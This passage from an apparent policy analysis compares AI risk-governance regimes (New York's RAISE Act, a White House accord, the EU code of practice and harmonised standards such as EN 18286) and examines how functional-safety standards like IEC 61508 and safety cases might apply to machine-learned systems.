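New York has also created a specialised regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT will administer the Act, and large developers operating in the state must register with it. The Department can issue further rules, so New York could later make its requirements more specific without a new statute. The law firm Davis Polk notes that DIGIT and the state's Attorney General will each enforce some of large developers' duties. The Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New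 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The same article describes a new research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. That would give New York specialists whose job includes reading the frameworks critically, which California lacks. It is less clear what DIGIT could do about a framework that covers every required subject but sets lenient thresholds.

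### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The text itself takes up one page. It asks companies that train and deploy the most capable models to set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems
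2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them

The Accord is self-regulation with the same structure as management-based regulation, but it requires less in writing. Companies do not have to publish a framework or define a threshold. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord also does not specify what an auditor must test or who is qualified to do so. The audit reports can remain secret. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they may fill some of these gaps themselves.

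The first deadlines came from a 3 December meeting between officials and the companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Because the auditors are due to be hired a month before the minimum standards are due, it is unclear what they will check the controls against.

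No agency supervises the Accord, and breaking it carries no penalty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. But SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have carried out the Accord's controls might be held liable in California. The Accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

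The four sets of rules compare as follows:

| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | State law | State law from January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Written framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where necessary | Public, with some redactions | Public | None required |
| Must show that the risk is acceptable | Yes | No | No | No |
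| Review | At least every 12 months | At least yearly | At least yearly | Continuing oversight by the board committee |
| First report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | No duty |
| Who can enforce it | The AI Office, through the AI Act | California's Attorney General | DIGIT and New York's Attorney General | Nobody |

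Of the four, only the EU code requires a company to defend its thresholds to a regulator, though that particular duty covers only signatories.

### When companies choose their own thresholds

A company earns money by releasing models, and a strict threshold can delay a release, so a company that chooses its own threshold has an incentive to choose a lenient one. Competition strengthens this incentive, because a company with strict limits may lose customers to a rival with looser ones. Even an honest company may be too optimistic about its own product. On this view, a law that makes companies follow their own rules mostly gives official approval to what they already wanted to do.

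The usual reply is that the EU code also requires a company to explain why the risk below its chosen threshold is acceptable. The AI Office sees the unredacted framework and the test results, and can ask for more samples of the model's behaviour. At least once a year, the company must reassess whether the framework is adequate. Harrow may choose five networks as its threshold, but it has to defend that number to AI Office staff who have also read Linden's framework.

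Having the AI Office set one threshold for every company would also have drawbacks. The office would need to know which test best predicts real attacks, and the companies probably know more about that than it does. A mistake would affect every model in Europe. When companies use different tests, one test may catch a problem that another misses.

The reply is convincing only if the AI Office can recognise a bad justification. An official with little technical knowledge can check whether Harrow sent its framework on time, defined a tier that its model has not reached, and explained its last update. But the AI Office needs specialists to judge whether breaking into five simulated networks is a serious warning sign, whether Harrow's testers gave the model good enough tools, and whether a better test already exists.

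Food safety shows how easily a regulator can end up in that position. In the early years of HACCP, the Food and Drug Administration managed to inspect fish processors only once a year. On about half of the visits, the production line the inspectors had chosen was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. After three years, most processors still did not have a plan that complied with the rules.

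The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw. They could check whether a plant was following its plan, but most of them didn't know enough about bacteria to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

The AI Office has far fewer plans to read, and its safety unit of about 40 people could study each of them properly. But AI companies can pay the same specialists much more, and the companies' methods change faster than a meat plant's.

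Coglianese and Lazer describe a further difficulty that more staff would only partly solve. Management-based regulation relies on what firms know about their own hazards. If only an expert insider would notice a hazard, the firm can leave it out of its plan without much fear of discovery. For example, if Harrow's engineers find that the model does far better with an unusual set of tools, an outsider may never think to try them. Whistleblower protection helps, as does testing by independent evaluators who get enough time and access.

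California's system depends less on technical skill. The Attorney General mainly has to compare what a company did with what it promised, which is ordinary work for lawyers, although they may need experts to establish the facts. But nobody has to judge whether the promise was worth making. Publishing the frameworks partly makes up for this, since researchers and journalists can compare them and embarrass the company with the weakest one.

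Comparing companies may also be the AI Office's most practical tool. The AI Office can ask Harrow why it never tests beginners when Linden does, even without its own theory of cyber risk. If Linden's method is better, the state-of-the-art requirement gives the AI Office a reason to expect Harrow to improve. But if every company sets a similarly lenient threshold, none will stand out. The AI Office would then need its own view of how much risk is acceptable, which the code does not supply.

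## How codes of practice differ from technical standards

The EU code leaves Harrow, the imaginary company with 20 simulated networks, to decide how many break-ins are too many. A technical standard, which sets specifications or tests for a product, system or process, could set the same limit for every company. The EU relies on standards for high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that ranks job applicants. By late October 2026 only one of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, had legal effect. It can be compared fairly directly with the code because both support the AI Act.

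| | The EU code | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose AI models | Quality management by providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Authors | Thirteen independent experts | A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC |
| Time from invitation or request to official acceptance | About one year | Almost three and a half years |
| Legal effect | A way to demonstrate compliance | Authorities must presume compliance |
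| Price | Free | From €149.80 for the German edition |

### Who has to prove what

The Commission requests harmonised standards to support EU laws. Once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the law. Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, limits this presumption of conformity to the requirements that the standard covers.

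The European Commission describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority has to disprove conformity. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and the firm manages quality as EN 18286 requires. An authority that considers the firm's procedures inadequate must show what is wrong with them. But the standard covers only the quality management system, so it does not protect the firm if the software discriminates against women.

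Harrow is in a weaker position. The EU code's opening objectives describe it as a guide to demonstrating compliance, but state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If the AI Office questions Harrow's safeguards, Harrow can point to the code, but the Office does not have to presume that Harrow complies.

An authority can rebut the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can also object to a standard that the Commission has already cited, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation. Codes and standards also differ less in practice than in law, because the Commission has said that it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. A cautious company would still prefer the presumption, because the Commission's enforcement priorities are much easier to change than the Act.

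### Three and a half years for one standard

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline. A revised request in June 2025 extended the deadline to August, but the committee missed that too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

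The committee had a hard job because the law its experts were writing standards for was still changing. The first request came a year before the Act was final. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's in-house research service, reports that members often struggled to agree even on which projects to start and what each should cover. JTC 21 is also very large, with more than 1,000 experts and 40 projects, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards, according to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*.

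The Commission ruled out adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, as a shortcut, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. Existing international standards mostly address risks to the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act addresses risks to the people the AI affects. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and still found problems with the level of detail in the requirements and how the standards fitted together.

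In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, to try to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would still go to its working group and then to a public enquiry, but the organisations would skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well.

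When the vote is skipped, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A researcher may find a serious flaw during the enquiry and still see it published.

EN 18286 was approved in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and was published in July. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). European Parliament Research notes that the other requested standards were still in development in October.

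By then the EU had changed the law. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, list the delayed standards and member states' slowness in setting up their own authorities among the reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, the firm with the recruitment software has no high-risk duties, so the presumption has nothing to cover.

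Starting the comparison with the code in May 2023 is a little unfair. From the Act's publication in July 2024, EN 18286 took 27 months to gain legal effect, while the code took just over a year to be published and accepted. The code also missed its deadline by two months, but its duties began on time.

The high-risk rules could in principle have done the same, because harmonised standards are voluntary. The European Commission could also have written "common specifications" as a substitute. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it said that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

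### Who takes part and who can read the result

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies and work by consensus, whereas the people who drafted the code could settle its text themselves. JTC 21's members therefore have more formal power than the code's participants had.

Using that power takes a lot of time. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about international standards, using fairness in large language models as a case study. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some interviewees said that companies place experts in several national committees, which gives them extra influence in ISO and the IEC, where each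 country has one vote.

Several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from technical standard-setting. A language model, unlike a plug, works without a shared standard, so they had little reason to take part. The process of drafting the EU code involved these developers more, but it also gave them better access to the drafters than most other participants had.

How far industry dominates JTC 21 is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies controlled AI standard-setting. The European Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure could understate industry's influence, because an "independent" may be a consultant to technology companies. Outsiders cannot easily check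 this, since the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Smaller interests also seem to have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to it from the start. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways for it to encourage more openness.

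Anyone can download the EU code for free, but DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells EN 18286 from €149.80. That price is trivial for a company but less so for a student or a small charity. If all 31 planned harmonised standards were priced the same, a full set would cost more than €4,600.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose the standards it has cited, which should now include EN 18286, but this does not extend to drafts. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the court took no position on minutes or lists of participants, so the right to read a standard may not include a right to see records of who asked for its requirements.

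### How exact an AI standard can be

People usually expect standards to be specific and codes to be general. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should be precise enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Their tests should be reproducible, so that two competent assessors would reach the same result. Their requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity.

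The EU code would do badly against this checklist because much of it depends on words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art". Two assessors could easily disagree about whether Harrow's safeguards are appropriate.

But AI standards cannot be as exact as the standard for plugs. The JRC brief acknowledges that it may be impossible to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says standards should regulate how a provider chooses its measures and thresholds, and what evidence it needs to justify the choice. The brief takes much the same approach to human oversight and robustness. A company following such a standard would set its own threshold and justify it, much as Harrow does under the code.

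EN 18286 is even less like a product test. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers how organisations define, implement and maintain a quality management system. A literal reading of the Commission's rule against requirements on the company would exclude it, although the Act requires providers to have such a system. The first harmonised standard for AI is therefore largely a meta-standard, whereas the code of practice gives some technical detail, such as specifying 256-bit encryption in its section on protecting models from theft.

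Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards, which give guidance on rules and processes, from specifications, which set detailed technical requirements. One document can do both for a shipping container, but they conclude that advanced AI needs specifications as a separate layer below standards. For example, a standard might call for evaluating a model before release, and a specification would supply the benchmark.

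According to a member of JTC 21, if a committee's experts cannot agree on any evidence that would show a system to be safe enough, the standard offers that system no way to comply, though this is usually left implicit. If the law makes the standard compulsory, the company cannot sell the system. The member said the worst technologies are the easiest to deal with, because the experts soon agree that no method could verify them. The member added that the AI Act provides other legal routes, but all of them involve some expert scrutiny.

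On this account, disagreement leads to caution. That depends on the committee being willing to leave a product out, and some of its members may work for the company that makes it. They can more easily agree on a requirement to test the system "appropriately", which everyone can accept because it leaves the disagreement unresolved. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so a company whose product is left out loses the presumption of conformity but can still try to persuade the authorities by other means.

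According to someone who had worked on standards for medical robots, committees in that field often wait for the first product of a new kind to reach the market and then copy its maker's approach. Until then, each company has to convince the regulator with its own reasoning, and many avoid machine learning rather than take the risk. Waiting works tolerably well when the regulator can keep a product off the market until it is convinced. Developers of general-purpose AI models don't need such approval in the EU, so millions of people may already be using a model by the time a committee can copy its developer's approach.

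### The argument for writing a code first

If standards are slow to develop and cannot yet be very exact, it seems sensible to begin with a code. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues make a more general version of this argument in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). A principle might require an AI system to be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to test the system under a named protocol. Rules are more predictable and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would serve its aims.

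Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles for the most advanced AI and probably moving towards rules over time. Their recommendation depends on regulators closely supervising how developers apply the principles and on governments urgently building up the regulators' expertise. Without these conditions, developers can interpret a principle as requiring little more than they want it to.

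Applied to codes and standards, the argument has four premises:

1. Methods for testing and controlling advanced models change faster than a standards committee can reach consensus.
2. Drafters can write and revise a code faster than a standard.
3. If the law gives companies a good reason to follow the code, most of them will.
4. Experience with the code will show which practices deserve to become standards.

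JTC 21's record supports the first premise, and so do Roberts and Ziosi's interviews. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. Attempts to include more people sometimes slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that standards bodies concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, and on processes and management. They would leave "leading-edge" tests to faster groups, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes, and link those groups more closely with the standards bodies.

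But fairness is especially hard to standardise, because people disagree about the goal as well as the method. One interviewee said that a standard built on an American discrimination test, which compares selection rates between groups, would be illegal to apply in the United Kingdom. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network raises no such conflict. Some other parts of AI safety, such as encryption and record keeping, are also stable enough to standardise now. The first premise therefore supports starting with a code on some subjects, but gives little reason to postpone standards on all of them.

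The evidence for the second premise covers only how quickly codes are written. The EU code was quicker to write than a standard, but its reviews are planned for at least every two years, and ISO can write a new standard in that time. The code was also quicker partly because people had less time to object.

Having a small group draft a code quickly risks capture, in which the regulated companies gain control of the rules. The drafters depend heavily on whoever can supply detailed technical comments at short notice, which usually means the companies. Standards bodies face the same trade-off between speed and scrutiny. Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's faster procedures, which let an outside organisation submit a text it has already written, increase the risk of corporate capture because they involve less scrutiny.

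Uptake is the strongest argument for codes of practice. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that few companies use international AI standards, mainly because they have little incentive to. The EU code is backed by the AI Act, and most of the leading American developers signed it in full. Legal backing did not persuade every company, since Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only part, but few voluntary documents on AI have had as much uptake among the most important companies.

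Critics can reply that the code provides weak legal certainty. A company may spend a lot on following the code and still hear from the AI Office that it has not done enough. The code may also be inconsistent with the Commission's guidelines. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the two, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). The inquiry also covers how the Commission decides whether to give the code general validity across the EU.

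Some uncertainty is useful for safety, though. If Harrow had a presumption of conformity, it could do only what the standard required, even when its engineers knew of a danger that the standard had missed. The authorities would then have to find the danger and prove that it mattered. Under the code, Harrow has a reason to deal with the danger before the authorities find it. That benefit is worth having while the methods are immature, but it shrinks as they improve.

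The Commission has in effect adopted the fourth premise. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission would test the code before requesting standards for general-purpose models, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. By October 2026 it had still not requested them. Article 40 requires the Commission to issue requests "without undue delay", but the passage on general-purpose models adds "as applicable", which gives it some room to wait.

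There are good reasons to wait before requesting a standard. A request made now would probably go to European bodies that haven't finished most of the high-risk standards, and would ask them to standardise tests on which experts disagree. But a temporary code could shape whatever replaces it. By 2030 the signatories will have built their procedures around the code, and a standards committee that includes their employees will find it much easier to write down what the signatories already do than to ask for more. The delay is worthwhile if the AI Office uses it to find out which tests predict real failures. Otherwise, experts will still disagree about the tests in 2030, and the signatories' procedures will be harder to change.

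### How two British codes became standards

The European standards body ETSI has twice turned a British code of practice into a standard. The first code, the *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, was published in October 2018 and had 13 guidelines for makers of internet-connected products such as cameras, toys and door locks. The first three guidelines covered default passwords, a public contact for reporting security flaws, and software updates.

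ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The British government meanwhile decided that too few manufacturers were following the code voluntarily. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022. Its first security requirements took effect in April 2024, five and a half years after the code was published.

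The law adopted only three of the code's 13 subjects, and it softened one of them. Under the code, manufacturers should keep software updated, whereas the law requires them only to state how long they will supply security updates. An inspector can quickly check a published date, but judging whether the updates were good enough would take far more time and skill. A manufacturer that meets certain provisions of EN 303 645 is treated as complying with the corresponding legal requirements, so the standard works rather like a harmonised one in the EU. ETSI also wrote a separate specification for how laboratories should test products against the standard, which is the kind of extra layer that Roberts and Ziosi recommend for AI.

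The second code followed the same path to a European standard in about a year, compared with 20 months for connected devices. In January 2025 the government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, with 13 principles, and planned from the start to take it to ETSI. ETSI published a technical specification that spring and a European standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026.

A European standard is not necessarily a harmonised one. In November 2025, Hennessy and Mügge counted 56 ETSI standards on AI, published or in development, and knew of none that ETSI was writing to meet the Commission's request under the AI Act. EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard under the Act in October 2026, so a company that followed EN 304 223 gained no presumption of conformity.

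ETSI could move quickly partly because the code was already written much like a standard, and ETSI kept its 13 principles. One of them tells developers to conduct appropriate testing and evaluation. With passwords, the move from code to standard gave laboratories a definite question to answer, which was whether a device shares its default password with every other unit. An auditor who applies the AI standard still has to decide what testing is "appropriate", which is no easier than it was under the government's code.

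## Safety-engineering standards and machine learning

Engineers who design the emergency shutdown system for a chemical plant work out how much risk the system has to remove. An international standard, IEC 61508, then lists the methods, including tests, that suit that amount of risk. Committees have adapted the standard for cars, machinery, process plants and other fields. This approach relies on knowing in advance what the system should do, which is hard to specify for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

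### One parent standard and its family

ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), is a guide for committees that write safety standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Since some risk always remains, the guide discourages using "safe" as a label and recommends, for example, "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

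Guide 51 also ranks the ways of reducing risk. A design that removes the hazard comes first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions, because devices fail and people ignore instructions. In a plug, for example, the position of the live pins is part of the design and the fuse is a protective device. Requirements should be verifiable, such as a stopping distance for a machine travelling at 20 km/h. The committee must also decide whether to assess the risk itself, which it can do for known hazards, or leave the assessment to the manufacturer.

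The guide recommends layers of standards so that committees don't each invent their own approach. A basic safety standard contains principles for a wide range of products, a group standard covers a family of products, and a product standard covers one product or a narrow range. The lower layers refer to the higher ones as far as possible.

IEC 61508 is the basic standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working when needed. An example is a sensor that detects rising pressure and closes a valve. The IEC published the first edition between 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, committees build sector standards on it, and manufacturers apply it directly when no sector standard exists or when they sell the same controller to several industries. The sector standards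 include IEC 61511 for process plants, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 62061 for machinery.

The IEC 61508 family is not a strict hierarchy. Machinery makers may use ISO 13849 instead of IEC 62061, because ISO 13849 was already well established when IEC 62061 was introduced. Sector standards also influence the parent standard, IEC 61508. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), many topics in the planned third edition of IEC 61508 are already in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262.

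### From a hazard to an integrity level

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously about once every two years. The plant's engineers identify this hazard in a workshop and estimate that a relief valve deals with nine cases in ten, which leaves one case every 20 years. The company will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 4,000 years. An automatic shutdown for the remaining cases may therefore fail no more than once in every 200 times it is needed.

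IEC 61508 sorts reliability targets for safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts less than once a year, the level depends on how often it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, the level depends on dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Failures when needed | Dangerous failures in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours |
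| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours |

The reactor's shutdown function needs SIL 2. The engineers can calculate how often its parts will fail at random, for instance because a valve sticks. They can't calculate the effect of a programmer's mistake in the same way, because the mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions arise.

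IEC 61508 deals with such mistakes by grading techniques for each level, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". In the first edition of Part 7, IEC (2000) recommended the programming language C at SIL 1 but advised against it at SIL 3 and SIL 4. It highly recommended a restricted version of C, with coding rules and automated code analysis, at every level. A team may still use a technique that is "not recommended", but it has to justify the choice to its assessor.

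The team then verifies each stage of the work against the one before it, and validates the finished system. Process plants must have an independent assessment before start-up. The operator counts failures for as long as the plant runs, and if the valve sticks more often than expected, the operator must test it more often or replace it.

### Why machine learning fits badly

All of these steps depend on a specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces in full, explains that in machine learning, the choice of training data replaces the specification. An engineer can write that a car must detect every pedestrian, but can't list every case that counts as a pedestrian, such as a person in a wheelchair.

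Learned behaviour is also hard to divide into parts. In ordinary safety software, engineers match each hazard with a countermeasure and test each countermeasure separately. But if they add pictures of wheelchair users to a model's training data, the model may also respond differently to cyclists. They also can't choose tests by looking at a neural network's structure, because it doesn't correspond to the structure of the problem.

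In the 1980s, Lundteigen recounts, many engineers had similar doubts about ordinary software and questioned whether programmable controllers should replace relays in safety systems. Software was harder to understand than wiring and easier to change, and its faults could stay hidden for years. IEC 61508 came out of the effort to solve these problems, which is some reason to expect that standards can eventually accommodate AI. But a standard for AI needs another kind of evidence, because nobody can read millions of learned weights and trace each one to a requirement, as a reviewer can with the lines of a controller's code.

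Accounts differ on how IEC 61508 treats AI. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit it. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a post by an Analog Devices engineer, reports that Part 3 advises against AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. The table entry on AI is narrower than either account suggests, because it covers only "artificial intelligence – fault correction". In 2000 the IEC described this technique as using AI to forecast and correct faults while a system runs, with rules that might come directly from the specification. Its references date from the 1980s, so the entry can hardly be a considered judgment on modern image recognition.

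The standard's general criteria for software, which Lundteigen also discusses, are the more serious obstacle. They include a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. These would be hard for a learned model to meet even if the IEC deleted the entry on AI.

IEC is preparing a new edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, and the draft of Part 3 (2025) had completed its enquiry stage by May 2025. Gofore expected the main parts to be published in 2027, with some provision for AI but little detail.

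### Thirty million hours

If nobody can inspect a model properly, a company might try to test it for long enough to be confident. Suppose that a learned component runs continuously and must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the limit for SIL 3. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence, the test must be so long that a component exactly at the limit would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time:

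e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

If λ is one in 10 million, t is about 30 million hours, or more than 3,400 years. The IEC gives the same formula, but its table lists 30 million hours under SIL 2 because it uses the strictest failure rate in each band. Testing many copies at once takes less time. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, each car would need to drive for 3,000 hours, or about four months day and night. If the fleet had one dangerous failure, the total needed would rise to about 47 million hours.

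The result holds only under these assumptions:

- The test includes the same situations as real use, in the same proportions.
- The failure rate is constant, and a failure-free hour is equally informative whenever it occurs.
- Testers notice every dangerous failure.
- The component does not change.

The first condition is hard to satisfy on a road. Thirty million hours on dry motorways provide little evidence of how a car will perform in a city in snow, and 10,000 cars with the same model have the same blind spots. The third condition is harder to satisfy than it appears, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may miss the person by luck and leave no record of a failure. Even for ordinary software, the IEC warned that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

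Retraining violates the last assumption, because the new model may do better overall and still fail in a situation that the old one handled. The old test hours therefore no longer support the claim. Engineers can keep some of the evidence if they can show that a change does not affect the tested behaviour, which is often possible for a separate module of ordinary software but seldom for a neural network. A carmaker that updated its model every three months would have to restart the four-month test each time, before completing it.

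### Other kinds of evidence

TR 5469 classifies AI by how far existing methods can deal with it. Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, such as a simple formula with parameters set by hand. For Class II, existing standards cover part of the problem and extra methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. TR 5469 offers no way to use Class III technology in a safety function, but allows it elsewhere in a machine if the designers isolate it well enough.

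Designers can therefore sometimes leave the safety function to something simpler than a learned model. In 2000, the IEC described a "safety bag", an independent computer that checks whether the main computer's actions are safe, not whether they are correct. A learned model could steer a robot arm while a light barrier cuts the power as soon as anyone comes near.

This doesn't work when the danger is hard to recognise. A monitor that stops a car for pedestrians must detect pedestrians, which is the task that required machine learning. A human supervisor doesn't always help either. In an example from TR 5469, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over because the car seems to be driving too carefully.

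TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information rather than requirements. Lundteigen reported in July 2026 that work was under way to turn it into a formal standard. The successor series, ISO/IEC 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

Carmakers have had ISO/PAS 8800 since December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough for the situation. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the AI, manage their data throughout its life, and build an argument that the result is acceptably safe. "PAS" stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs.

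A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that AI developers need one because their methods differ greatly from those that safety standards recommend, so they can't show that they followed accepted practice. The guidance names ten subjects for the argument, including data, security and human factors, but acknowledges that there are no generally agreed norms for AI.

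The University of York's AMLAS method divides the safety argument for a machine-learned component into six stages. Developers define the component's role, set its safety requirements, and then address data, training, verification and deployment in turn. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe the techniques behind it. It sets out what the case must cover, and an assessor judges how thorough the case is. The standard can therefore accommodate new methods, but it gives assessors no table showing which methods are good enough at each level of risk. Its preface warns that conformance doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle.

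### A safety case for one component

A hypothetical warehouse truck drives itself at walking pace. A conventional laser scanner near the floor stops the truck when anything blocks its path. About once every two years, somebody leans out from a shelf above the scanner's beam, and a camera system with a learned model must detect them. The tolerable rate is one such collision in 200 years of a truck's operation, so the camera system may miss no more than one person in 100.

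| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The truck needs the camera only for people above the beam | Hazard analysis and the scanner's certificate | A new shelf layout that hides people from the scanner |
| The truck can stop in time once the camera detects someone | Braking tests with the heaviest load | A wet floor or worn brakes |
| The data cover the people and conditions in this warehouse | A record of the postures, clothing and lighting in the images | A new uniform |
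| The model misses no more than one person in 100 | 300 staged trials without a miss | Trials that are too alike or unlike real events |
| The evidence stays valid | New trials after each update, and a log of near misses | Near misses that nobody reports |

The 300 trials come from the same calculation as the 30 million hours, with a target of one in 100. The team could run them in a few days and repeat them after every update. The one-in-100 target is acceptable because the scanner deals with most of the risk and the warehouse is closed and familiar. The case would need further work before it applied to another warehouse.

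Setting the case out like this lets an assessor challenge each claim separately. For example, if the same three actors performed all 300 trials under the same lamps, the trials were not independent, and the evidence is much weaker than 300 independent trials would provide. A missing row is harder to notice. The people who write a safety case usually want to sell the product, and they can't include a danger they haven't thought of. UL 4600's list of compulsory subjects helps them think of dangers they would otherwise miss, but only ones foreseen when the standard was written.

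### A parent standard for general-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where people will use it or for what, but a parent standard may still be possible. IEC 61508 sets out the order of work without specifying the application, which could be a boiler or a railway. It leaves each sector to identify its hazards and decide how much risk is tolerable.

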